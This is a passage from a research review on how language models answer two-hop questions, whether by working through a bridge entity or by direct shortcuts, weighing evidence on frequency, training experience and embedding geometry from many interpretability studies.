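| 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 10,000,000 | 2 | 100 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 10.0 |

The pair with 50,000 shared documents has the same PMI as the pair with 100, though a model gets 500 times as many chances to learn the link. The pair with the highest PMI shares only one document, which could easily be a coincidence. So the raw count is still useful. PMI measures how much the head's name would help in predicting the answer, while the count measures how many chances the model had to learn the link. A shortcut presumably needs both to be fairly high.

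Chance co-occurrence also complicates Yang and colleagues' results on SOCRATES, because they excluded a query if its head and answer appeared together in even one document. By the formula, an answer found in 10 million of their 4.8 billion documents would be expected to share one document by chance with a head found in about 480. Real documents aren't random draws, so this estimate is rough, but the filter must remove many queries just because both entities are common. The remaining queries will tend to have a rare head or a rare answer, so some of the drop in accuracy on SOCRATES could come from rarity instead of the loss of shortcuts.

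Frequency also shows up more clearly inside a model than co-occurrence does. Using model features, Merullo and colleagues could estimate the frequency of a fact's object fairly well on held-out relations, but their estimates of how often the subject and object appeared together were only marginally better than the baseline.

### Frequency as a rule of thumb

The clearest evidence that models use frequency as a shortcut comes from questions that compare two entities, such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can recall both areas and compare them, or it can pick the name that appeared more often in its training data. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of open models, so the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

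In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with varying amounts of correctly answered comparisons. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression to predict the model's choice from how often the entities had appeared so far, their order in the question and their true values. They measured each feature's importance by how much accuracy the regression lost without it.

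Early in training, the models picked the more frequent entity. This tendency peaked around step 200 and faded by step 1,000, regardless of the number of solved comparisons in the data. The models then tended to choose an entity by its position in the question. They learned to compare the true values only if solved comparisons made up at least 0.1% of the data. With 1%, they skipped the phase of choosing by position.

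When Chan and colleagues resampled the text so that countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation, though the resampling also changed what the text was about.

The same order appeared in OLMo 2 32B, which was trained only on natural text. At its earliest public checkpoint, frequency was the most important feature in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included 8 of the 9 versions that ask for the smaller entity. The more frequent entity is usually the wrong answer in those versions, so partial knowledge of the right answers doesn't explain the result alone.

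Some of this bias survives in finished models. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on comparisons in which the more popular entity was the right answer exactly half the time, independently of word order, word associations and the model's own knowledge of the numbers. The models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the right answer was the more popular entity.

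These queries are all comparisons, not two-hop queries. Both possible answers are in the question, so a slight preference for the more common name can decide the answer. The Johansson question doesn't name the United States, so the model has to produce it and rank it above every other country. For the results to carry over, the preference for common answers would have to be strong enough to affect the answer despite everything the model has learned about the head. Even then, the results would support only the claim about answer frequency, because a comparison has no separate head or bridge.

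Lehmann and colleagues also studied when models rely on their own numbers and when they follow surface cues. Larger models used their numbers more when these were accurate and consistent across prompts. If something similar happens with two-hop queries, frequent entities could favour the stepwise route, because models recall facts about them more accurately. The direct-association argument predicts the opposite for a frequent head. Lehmann and colleagues caution that their findings may not transfer to multi-hop reasoning.

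### When memory conflicts with the prompt

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tests whether frequency makes a stored answer harder to override. It repeats a 2023 experiment that gives a model a false statement, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model can answer London, from the prompt, or Warsaw, from memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller ran 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries on 31 models and estimated each country's frequency from how common its name is in web, Wikipedia and news text.

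Of the 31 models, 17 gave the memorised capital clearly more often for frequent countries. The table shows the percentage of answers that were memorised in some of the models, for the least and most frequent tenths of the countries.

| Model | Least frequent tenth | Most frequent tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4 | 0.3 |
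| Qwen3-32B | 11.4 | 9.3 |

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear in models trained on enough data to store even rare facts firmly. Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. But Qwen3-Base-4B was trained on as much data as the other Qwen3 models and shows one of the largest effects, so data can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a model also needs enough parameters to store the data. The frequency estimates may also be wrong for Qwen3, whose training data is private.

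The result for Qwen3-14B is less informative than it looks, because with this wording the model almost never gave the real capital, which left little room for frequency to matter. When an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" replaced the question, the model favoured the real capital 95% of the time. The flat result for Qwen3-Base-14B is harder to dismiss, because that model gave the real capital for about a quarter of each group.

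Co-occurrence might explain part of the effect, since a country that appears often also appears often with its capital. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) trained models on Wikipedia text with labelled entity mentions, including indirect ones such as "the team". Facts were harder to override through the prompt when the two entities had appeared together more often. The models answered 7.4% of questions overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together.

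These experiments test memory against a statement in the prompt, whereas in a two-hop query both the shortcut and the step-by-step route depend on memory. The results would support a shortcut for frequent heads only if frequency strengthened the direct link more than it strengthened the two separate facts. They are equally consistent with frequency favoring the step-by-step route. For example, if a question asks for the capital of the country where someone was born, and that country is Poland, a stronger memory of Warsaw as its capital makes the second hop more reliable.

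### One entity, several names

Frequency also depends on whether one counts the entity or each of its names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda et al., 2026) tested 13 models on the same facts under different names. When asked for David Guetta's occupation, Pythia-12B answered "DJ", but when asked for that of Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, it answered "actor". The models handled small spelling changes well, but aliases and abbreviations much less well.

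For the ten models with public training data, the researchers counted how often the entity was mentioned under any of its names and how often under the name in the question. They then measured how strongly each count correlated with accuracy, holding the other fixed. For Pythia-12B, the partial correlation was 0.142 for the entity count and 0.074 for the name count. With the main Wikipedia names alone, it was 0.148 for the entity count and close to zero for the name count. So models seem to share some knowledge across an entity's names, but the effects are small. A partial correlation of 0.142 accounts for about 2% of the remaining variation.

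These are single-hop questions scored for accuracy, and Nishida and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. But changing the name would help researchers study which route a model takes. Asking about Robyn Fenty instead of Rihanna uses a rarer name for the same person, while the true birth year, the host country and the singer's links to Barbados stay the same. If the model's direct link from the singer to Barbados depends on the name "Rihanna" more than its recall of her birth year does, the change should weaken the shortcut more than the stepwise route. If the model needs the familiar name for both, it would probably just do worse.

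### What a two-hop test could show

No published study appears to vary the frequency of the head or bridge entity in two-hop queries and measure which route the model takes. Such a study could swap the bridge entity inside the network and compare the effect between common and rare entities.

The two arguments predict opposite results for the head entity. If fame mainly adds direct links between the head and the answer, swapping 1984 for 1988 should change the answer less for Johansson than for an obscure person born in the same year. If fame mainly strengthens the model's knowledge of the birth year, the swap should change the answer more for Johansson.

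The swap should matter more when the bridge entity is common in the training data, because both hops are easier. But it could matter less if a common bridge often appears in passages that also mention the head entity and the answer, since the model could then learn to connect the head entity to the answer directly.

Editing the model's weights would be a less reliable test than swapping the bridge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, fine-tuned four models on false facts and then retested them on connected facts they had previously answered correctly. The models were more likely to get a connected fact wrong if its answer was popular. If an edit to Johansson's birth year changed the answer from "the United States", the change might therefore be a side effect of the edit rather than a sign that the model had used the year.

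The predicted effect of the answer's frequency depends on whether the bridge's contribution is measured in logits or as a share of the answer's lead. In the earlier invented example, the United States leads South Korea by 6.0 logits, 4.0 of which come from the bridge. Suppose the United States becomes more common in the training data, and this adds 2.0 to its lead on any question about a host country. The lead rises to 8.0, and the bridge's share falls from 67% to 50%, even though the bridge still contributes 4.0. The mix has shifted towards the shortcut without any change in the stepwise computation, so a study would need to report the drop in logits as well as the share.

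## The case that experience with the bridge entity decides

A bridge entity can be common in the training data without the model learning to use it partway through a computation. Training on "Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984" teaches a model to produce 1984, and training on "Los Angeles hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics" teaches it to look up a host when 1984 is in the text. Neither directly teaches it to look up the host from a 1984 that exists only inside the network, which the Johansson question requires.

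On this view, a model can work step by step only if training has taught it to identify the bridge entity in question from a description. Otherwise it either takes a shortcut or gets the answer wrong. How often the bridge appears in training matters only indirectly. A bridge with a million mentions could be useless in a two-hop query if every passage names it outright, while a rarer one could work well if writers often refer to it by description.

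### Countries and years

The main evidence from full-size models is a large gap between types of bridge. Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on SOCRATES, their dataset of queries whose head and answer don't appear together in public corpora. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two best, had latent composability of 82.6% and 84.5% when the bridge was a country, but only 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year.

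Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, because the measure counts only queries for which the model knows both single facts. The models can also use years well once they have written them down. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's composability from 7.6% to 92.8% across the whole dataset, which is almost entirely year queries. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work out the birth year silently and use it didn't help (6.1%).

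Yang and colleagues suggest that models may more often learn facts about countries together, or already combined, during pretraining. That is plausible, since people often write about "her home country's anthem" and rarely about the Nobel laureate of somebody's birth year. But the researchers are extrapolating from fine-tuning studies, and they call the idea speculative and untested.

There are other possible explanations. About three quarters of the 166 country queries ask for a national anthem, while about three quarters of the year queries ask who won a prize or a golf tournament, and anthems may simply be easier to retrieve. The model may also often fail in the first hop, before it has formed the year. In the Patchscopes comparison mentioned earlier, which used Mistral 7B, year bridges turned up less often than country bridges. But the Patchscopes prompt lists a video game, an actor and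 a company, so it may also be worse at eliciting a year than a country. The experience view is about what happens after the bridge has formed, and comparing country queries with year queries can't isolate that.

### Composing facts learned separately

Controlled experiments use invented facts so that researchers know what the model has practised. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on pairs of facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. The dataset had 693 such chains, with 30 wordings of each training question. For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps.

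On the other 243 chains, the models could recall the individual facts and did well with chain of thought, but scored at chance without it. In the two models where probabilities could be measured, the right answers were no more probable than answers shuffled from other questions. So the 450 worked chains did not enable the models to answer without chain of thought when the bridge entity, like Hay, had never served as a bridge before.

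Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama 3 and the second facts into layers 12–24, in case the model was storing the two facts in the wrong order. In a separate experiment, they added a training objective that pushed the hidden state at layer 10 to indicate the bridge. Neither worked. The models learned to form the bridge for the training questions but not for new ones.

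The models did better when only one fact was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, in pretraining. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. Because Hassan-Virtanen is fictional, the model can't have already had a direct link from her to Odersky.

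Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and didn't explain it, but the experience view would predict it. The invented fact always came first and the real one second. Scala appeared in a great deal of varied text in Llama 3's training data, so the model could have learned to look things up from an internal representation of Scala, which it had no chance to do with Hay. The view also predicts that the model would fail if the real fact came first and the invented one second, but the experiment didn't include that order.

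### Which fact needs the practice

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a cleaner test of this asymmetry, using an 8-layer transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 facts linking 2,000 symbolic entities. The training data included every fact on its own, plus 273,600 two-hop questions that together used 95% of the facts. The remaining 5% appeared only on their own.

The table shows how the model did on new two-hop questions. The last column is for a variant, discussed below, in which the upper and lower halves of the network share their weights.

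| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100% |
| Not practised | Practised | Partial success, later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Not practised | Near chance | 97% |
| Not practised | Not practised | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model could use a first fact that it had never been trained to combine with other facts, but it couldn't use a second fact of that kind, even after much longer training.

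When the model succeeded, it was using the bridge entity. The researchers took the layer 5 hidden state that held the bridge and replaced it with one from a different fact about the same entity. For Johansson, this would mean taking the state for 1984 from a sentence about someone else born that year. Early in training, the model usually got the answer wrong after the swap. Later it usually still got the answer right, and the rate at which it did so rose together with accuracy on new questions. Replacing the state with random noise reduced accuracy, so the answers did depend on that position. This is direct evidence of the stepwise route, though in a very small model.

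### Passing on an answer or looking one up

The same paper proposes a mechanism. Applied to the Johansson question, it goes as follows:

1. In training on the single fact, the model reads "1984" and the words about the Olympic host. The lower layers look up the United States.
2. By the middle of the network, the hidden state already encodes the United States. The upper layers only have to turn it into an output word, so they learn to pass on a finished answer.
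3. In the two-hop query, the lower layers are busy working out 1984 from Johansson's name.
4. The upper layers now receive 1984, and they have to combine it with the words about the host to look up the United States. Training on the single fact never required this of them. They learn it only if 1984 and its Olympic host have also appeared as the second hop of a two-hop question.

An unpractised first fact causes less trouble because the lower layers do the first lookup in both kinds of question.

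To test this, the researchers fitted a linear map from the hidden state at layer 5 to the state at the last layer. The fit was nearly perfect on single facts, so the upper layers were doing something close to linear, but it was much worse on two-hop questions. That agrees with the account, but the researchers tested it better by retraining only the upper layers. They trained these layers on the unpractised facts, given as pairs of hidden states, one for the entity and one for the relation, and included no two-hop questions. Accuracy rose substantially on the combinations that had failed. The model had therefore lacked a usable copy of those facts in its upper layers.

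Sharing weights between the two halves of the network has a similar effect, because facts stored in the lower layers are then also stored in the upper layers. It also forces both halves to represent entities in the same way. In the standard model, the representation of the bridge entity at layer 5 had almost no similarity to that of the same entity at layer 1 (a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 means the same direction). With shared weights, the similarity was 0.81. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, two models with shared weights answered 62% and 66% of questions in which neither fact had been practised.

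Balesni and colleagues suggest a related cause. A model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" forms a representation of Hay suited to producing the word "Hay", which may be a poor starting point for looking up where Hay was born. Either account would explain why writing out the bridge entity helps.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found some transfer of this kind in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. They trained a one-layer transformer to write out each step. Some facts appeared in training only on their own, never in a reasoning chain. On chains that needed those facts, the model was more accurate when trained on a mixture of single facts and worked chains than on either alone.

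It's unclear how far the mechanism applies to large pretrained models. The 8-layer transformer was trained on each fact in one fixed format, and its lower layers could always finish the lookup. A model with 80 layers, trained on many descriptions of the same fact, may store usable copies at several depths. That could be why Llama 3 could use Scala as a bridge even though no one deliberately trained it to.

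### How much practice it takes

A model can need many training questions to learn to answer two-hop questions, even when there are few facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on all the individual facts about a set of invented people, plus a sample of multi-hop questions, and tested them on the remaining questions. The table shows the smallest tested number of training questions that brought accuracy above 80%, with the number of possible questions in brackets.

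| Hops | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 (5,000) | 20,000 (40,000) |
| 3 | 20,000 (50,000) | 200,000 (800,000) |
| 4 | 80,000 (500,000) | 2,000,000 (16,000,000) |

The number of questions needed grew roughly exponentially with the number of hops, mainly because there were more ways to combine relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, the larger set needed no more than the 20,000 questions that had sufficed for two hops. Introducing easier questions first also reduced the number needed, though it still grew with each hop.

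These models did learn the stepwise route. Inside a successful four-hop model, each intermediate entity appeared at a deeper layer than the one before. But the tests probably didn't involve second-hop facts that the models hadn't practised. The larger two-hop set has about 2,000 facts that can serve as the second hop, so each would appear about ten times in 20,000 questions.

People don't write text with that density of two-hop questions about ordinary facts. If pretrained models need anything similar, their practice is probably concentrated on the few kinds of bridge entity that people often refer to indirectly. Countries are a likely example, which fits the gap in SOCRATES but doesn't establish its cause.

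### Practice that builds a shortcut

Experience can also raise accuracy without teaching a model to work step by step. The clearest example comes from a study that at first seems to support the experience view most strongly. Karmim and colleagues invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, an employer and so on, as well as one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two groups of 50,000, with every friend and enemy in the same group. The models read ordinary biographies of everyone, but only one group also appeared in text that combined facts. Karmim and colleagues tried nine mixtures of additional text. Two of the formats, with two-hop accuracy for people in the first group whose questions had been left out of fine-tuning, were:

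- "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", which leaves out the friend's name. Accuracy was 54%.
- "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", which includes it. Accuracy was 2%.

Mixing the plain-English and structured-data formats raised accuracy to 76%. For the second group, accuracy stayed at or below 2% under every mixture, although with the best mixture the model still answered 82% of single-hop questions about that group. A model with an architecture similar to Llama's showed the same pattern.

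Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to composition during pretraining is necessary, but the text that worked states the answer to the two-hop question outright. A model that has read that Halloway's friend was born in Ashford can answer by recalling that sentence, without working out that the friend is Delia Crane. The 2% accuracy with the other format fits this reading, because the model can predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane" there, so training does little to link Ashford to Halloway. The model with 76% accuracy could name people's friends and enemies only about 60% of the time. If it had needed the name to answer, its two-hop accuracy should have been lower, though it may have represented the friend well enough to answer without being able to write the full name. Karmim and colleagues themselves suspect that the text taught associations with particular people instead of a reusable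 method.

The same problem affects another of Balesni and colleagues' results. When they put both invented facts in the same training document, Llama 3 could answer some of the two-hop questions without written steps. But Russ and Showing then appear together, so the model can learn to link them directly. Accuracy fell back to chance when they placed facts about ten other chains between the two.

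### Teaching a model that Lennon is Lennon

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, researchers trained small transformers on single facts and on the trivial task of repeating each bridge entity. Given "John Lennon", the model had to answer "John Lennon". This additional training contained no combined facts. It was meant to make the model treat Lennon as the same thing whether he was an output or an input. With one kind of first-hop relation, the model went from failing two-hop questions it had never practised to answering nearly 100% of them correctly.

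This looks like strong support for the experience view, but the researchers show that the solution can be a shortcut. They analysed a simplified one-layer model that adds up a row of scores for each input word:

score(answer) = W[head, answer] + W[first relation, answer] + W[second relation, answer]

The model never looks up a bridge and then uses it. Here are some invented scores for "the spouse of the performer of Imagine":

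| Input | Lennon | McCartney | Ono | Eastman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| performer | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| spouse | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

Ono wins because of the 1 in the first row. No training example linked "Imagine" to Ono, so the 1 must come from the way the model stores its other facts. Lennon's row (not shown) has to favour both Lennon, for the repetition task, and Ono, for the fact about his spouse. Gradient descent on this model tends towards a matrix W with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which encourages rows to share patterns. The row for "Imagine" has to favour Lennon too, so it picks up part of the pattern in Lennon's row, including some of the weight on Ono. Without the repetition task, there is no such pattern to share, so the 1 becomes 0 and Ono ties with Eastman.

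The researchers prove that, with many entities and one relation per hop, the simplified model answers every such question correctly with the repetition task and gets every one wrong without it.

The trick works less well when each head leads to several bridges. If "Imagine" also has a producer who has a spouse, the row for "Imagine" will give both spouses high scores, and adding the score for "performer" can't separate them. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine, in both the simplified model and full transformers. Stronger regularisation, through weight decay or smaller initial weights, slowed the decline. It also brought the hidden state for the first hop closer to the one for the bridge, which looks more like working step by step.

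Pretrained models can already repeat words, so they may have something like this bridge from the start. The researchers fine-tuned several on single facts, then tested them with prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of". On questions the models had learned to answer, the right city also became more probable after this prompt. That could be a direct link from the novel to the city, or the model could be filling in the missing author, as the CaKE experiments suggest models sometimes do.

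### Bridges that the next layers can read

If experience decides, a model should have trouble reasoning from a fact it has only just learned. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* examines such facts in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning changed a fact, such as a person's citizenship to Japan, the models repeated the new fact 97–100% of the time. They already knew most of the second-hop facts, such as who Japan's head of state is. But they correctly answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions, compared with 51–54% for the same chains before the edit. CaKE, which adds practice questions written by another language model, did no better than plain fine-tuning.

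After the edit, the hidden state at the bridge in Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions at layer 24, up from 23% before. The model had learned to output "Japan" at the end, but the layers that do the second lookup still mostly received the old country.

The paper tests the second hop by replacing that one hidden state at the bridge with the original model's state after reading "This is about Japan". With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on the editing method. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the model could already do the second lookup, and it used whichever country was represented at the bridge.

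The paper then adds a term to the training objective that pulls the bridge towards this "reading" state. With no two-hop questions in training, the three models answered 62–71% of the two-hop questions correctly, more than they had with their original facts. On the fill-in-the-blank version, putting the old country back into the bridge of models trained this way cut accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%, as expected if they work step by step. On questions like the one about Scala, the method raised Llama 3 8B's score from 17% to 49%. The most it could have scored, given what it knew about the real entities, was 67%.

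The form of the bridge matters a lot. Pulling it towards the vector that makes the model output "Japan" gave only 22–23%, and pulling it towards the vector for "Japan" as an input word gave 25–27%. This supports Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that a bridge suited to output works poorly for lookup. It may also explain why their added objective failed, since it pulled the bridge towards the same two forms.

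These results narrow the experience view. The models succeeded without practice on the new chain or with the edited person as the start of one, but they needed a second fact that their later layers could already look up and a bridge in a form those layers could use. Pretraining had supplied the second fact, because the bridges were real entities such as Japan. The method hasn't been shown to work when both facts are invented, and the mechanism from the 8-layer transformer predicts that a readable bridge wouldn't be enough in that case.

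### When the stepwise route is closed

Most of these studies show when stepwise computation fails, not when a shortcut replaces it. If the facts are invented and appear in separate documents, the model has no direct link between question and answer to use as a shortcut. Llama 3 therefore scored at chance when it couldn't use Hay as a bridge to Showing. Many wrong answers also look like a stepwise computation that stopped halfway. After fine-tuning or CaKE, 25–56% of the errors on two-hop questions named the bridge entity, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state.

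A failure on real facts needn't be a shortcut either. In an example from Yang and colleagues, Qwen 2 72B could give the year Nyenrode Business University was founded, 1946, and the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature, Hermann Hesse. But when asked who won the prize in the year the university was founded, it answered Albert Camus. Camus wasn't simply its default guess for the prize, because it gave other names when the university's name was left out.

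The Johansson question is different because the direct link to the United States exists whether or not the model can use 1984 as a bridge. Practice with that bridge would determine how much the stepwise route adds, but it would not weaken the direct link.

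## The case that representation geometry decides

A network could store a direct link from Johansson to the United States in the arrangement of its vectors. Each token has an input embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, and an output embedding, which is its row in the unembedding matrix. A token gets a high score when the final hidden state points in the same direction as the token's output embedding. Suppose that for every person, the output embedding of the right host country equals the person's input embedding plus one fixed vector v. The network could then answer the Olympics question by adding v to Johansson's input embedding, without finding the year. If no such vector exists, it would have to go through the bridge.

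Older word vectors behaved a little like this. In a well-known example, Paris minus France plus Spain lands near Madrid, because the step from a country to its capital is roughly the same for both countries. Geometers call such a step a translation, but this section uses "shift" because one of the tasks below is translating into Spanish.

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether a shift of this kind predicts the route.

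### Tasks, prompts and the predictor

Nine of the 18 tasks chain two facts, such as a film's director and that director's birth year. In three others, the model gives a word's antonym in Spanish, German or French, and in four the last step is doubling a number. Of the remaining two, one involves reversing a shortened word and the other involves naming a colour after rotating its hue.

Each prompt contains ten solved examples followed by the query. For "Heartbreak Hotel", the examples pair other songs with years, and the model should continue with 1935, the year Elvis Presley was born. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out any mention of artists or births because naming these relations might push the model towards the stepwise route. They also made sure no example shared a head, bridge or answer with the query.

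When Llama 3 3B could do each step separately, it still failed on 20% to 100% of the combined questions, depending on the task. The analysis of whether the model took a shortcut or worked step by step uses only examples where it got both the single steps and the combination right. Six tasks had fewer than ten such examples and were excluded, leaving 12: the three antonym tasks, six chains of facts and three kinds of arithmetic.

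The measure of stepwise processing is the bridge's peak reciprocal rank under the logit lens. Some tasks have two possible bridges, and either one counts. For example, to add 100 to 922 and double the result, a model could add first and pass through 1,022, or double first and pass through 1,844.

To get the predictor, Khandelwal and Pavlick fit the shift on 100 examples of a task. If eᵢ is a head's input embedding (averaged over its tokens) and uᵢ is the output embedding of the answer's first token, the best-fitting shift is the average difference:

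v = (1/100) × Σ (uᵢ − eᵢ)

They then add v to the heads of the remaining examples and measure the cosine similarity between each result and the true answer's output embedding. The table shows this method on two invented tasks, with two dimensions instead of thousands and two fitting examples instead of 100.

| | Film to director's birth year | Word to Spanish antonym |
|---|---|---|
| First example, head and answer | (1, 0) and (5, 4) | (1, 0) and (3, −2) |
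| Second example, head and answer | (0, 1) and (4, 5) | (0, 1) and (−4, 3) |
| Average shift v | (4, 4) | (−1, 0) |
| New head (1, 1) plus v | (5, 5) | (0, 1) |
| True answer for the new head | (5, 4) | (3, 1) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The hypothesis is that the model will answer the film question directly and work through the antonym question step by step.

### How well geometry predicts the route

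Across the 12 tasks in Llama 3 3B, the better a shift fitted, the less the bridge appeared (r² = 0.65). In four other models, r² averaged about two thirds, ranging from 0.61 in Llama 3 8B to 0.75 in OLMo 2 7B. Geometry predicted accuracy poorly in those four models (r² between 0.05 and 0.20), so the tasks that suit a shift aren't simply the easy ones.

The correlation is strong but rests on few data points. With 12 independent tasks, a 95% confidence interval for an r² of 0.65 would run from about 0.19 to 0.89, but these tasks aren't independent, since three of them start by finding an antonym. The other models add less evidence than they seem to because they were tested on the same tasks.

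The choice of predictor also matters. The first version of the paper, from 2025, fitted a full linear map (answer ≈ W × head + b) and found an r² of 0.53 in Llama 3 3B. The 2026 revision switched to the shift and reported the linear map as an alternative. With the map, r² averaged 0.53 across the five models but was only 0.28 in Llama 3 8B. The low value may be a problem with the map, since W has millions of parameters, too many to estimate from 100 examples. Still, choosing the better of two predictors by their results on the same tasks tends to overstate how well it predicts.

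### Two groups or a sliding scale

In Llama 3 3B, 82% of the examples had a peak reciprocal rank either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Nearly all the film examples were at the low end, and nearly all the antonym-to-Spanish examples were at the high end. In the other four models, 77% to 85% of the examples fell in these two ranges. The examples of adding 100 and doubling fell anywhere between the extremes.

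The scale alone would produce much of this apparent split into two routes. The gap between the two cut-offs covers only ranks three to ten, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If ranks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about a tenth of the examples would fall in that gap, and the actual figure for Llama 3 3B is 18%. A histogram of the logarithm of the rank would better test whether there are two groups.

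### What the shift can know about a film

The input embedding is a poor place to look for facts about an entity. "Cape Fear" is represented there by one vector for "Cape" and one for "Fear", and each word has the same vector in any text. The average of the two can hardly encode that the film's director, Martin Scorsese, was born in 1942. The model has to recognise the film first, probably in its early and middle layers. A direct link from the film to 1942 could exist in those layers without appearing in the geometry that Khandelwal and Pavlick measure. The same is true of a link from "Scarlett Johansson" to the United States.

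The shift may fit the film task mainly because the answers are so alike. In the invented example, the prediction (5, 5) is exactly as close to the wrong answer (4, 5) as to the right one, yet it scores 0.99. Real birth years are also alike. Llama 3's tokenizer splits 1942 into "194" and "2", so the first token gives only the decade, and there are perhaps a dozen possible decades. If the output embeddings of these number tokens lie close together, a shift that lands anywhere among them will score well. The Spanish antonyms are all sorts of words, so no single shift can land near most of them.

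The paper's tests of the separate hops fit this explanation. A shift fitted to the second hop alone, from the director to the birth year, predicted the route almost as well as one fitted to the whole task (r² = 0.51). A shift fitted to the first hop predicted almost nothing (r² = 0.02). The second hop doesn't involve the film, so its geometry can't reveal a direct link from the film, but it has the same answers as the whole task.

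Work on single facts gives more reason for doubt. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tried several simple formulas for reproducing a model's own answers, and a plain shift did badly. Khandelwal and Pavlick's score is more lenient, because the shift only has to point roughly towards the right token, not pick it out. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues found that even a full linear formula can score well just because a relation has few possible answers. When they asked where people had studied, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a formula can match those answers without using any information about the person.

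*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) adds that the closer a relation is to linear, the more often models' wrong answers are of the right type, such as the wrong country. So geometry may capture the type of answer better than the answer itself. A simple control would be to predict the average answer for every head entity, then test whether adding the entity's embedding improves the prediction.

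Even if the answers explain the correlation, they could still affect the route. A model that only has to choose among a dozen decades may need only a rough association, while one that has to produce a particular Spanish word may need to find the English antonym first. The property that matters would then be the variety of possible answers.

### When the bridge doesn't show

The bridges also differ between tasks. In the film task the bridge is a person, and the first token of the name, such as "Martin", only weakly identifies them. In the antonym task the bridge is a single word, so the lens is more likely to detect it. The film task could therefore have both a low bridge score and a high geometry score for reasons unrelated to the route.

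When Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a form of Patchscopes that inserts the hidden state into a prompt of repeated tokens, the correlation dropped from 0.65 to 0.30. They suggest that the logit lens may be better suited to finding these bridges. But if geometry determined the route, a second detection method should have given a similar result, unless that method is very noisy.

Their patching experiment, described earlier, partly checks whether a blank lens result is a sign of the direct route. Patching had larger effects where the lens had shown a bridge, which supports that reading. However, they always inserted the new state at layer 18 and at about the same point in the query, a location chosen using examples with visible bridges. If an invisible bridge was somewhere else, the swap would have left it in place. The design also needs two tasks with the same first hop.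 Only one of the 18 tasks starts from a film, so the experiment can't test that task, which is the clearest case of direct processing.

In the arithmetic tasks, the patched state seemed to contain a finished answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick took a state from a run on adding 10 and doubling and patched it into a run on adding 100 and doubling. The second run's original answer became less likely, and the first run's answer became more likely. This is little evidence of whether either run used a bridge.

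A near-linear relation doesn't rule out a bridge either. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) modeled two-hop predictions as a linear transformation between two categories of words, but also found that the middle layers represented a set of possible intermediate answers. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, found that linear formulas for different relations often extract the same broad property. One such property is the country something belongs to, which is the bridge in a question about the capital of a landmark's country.

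### From tasks to individual queries

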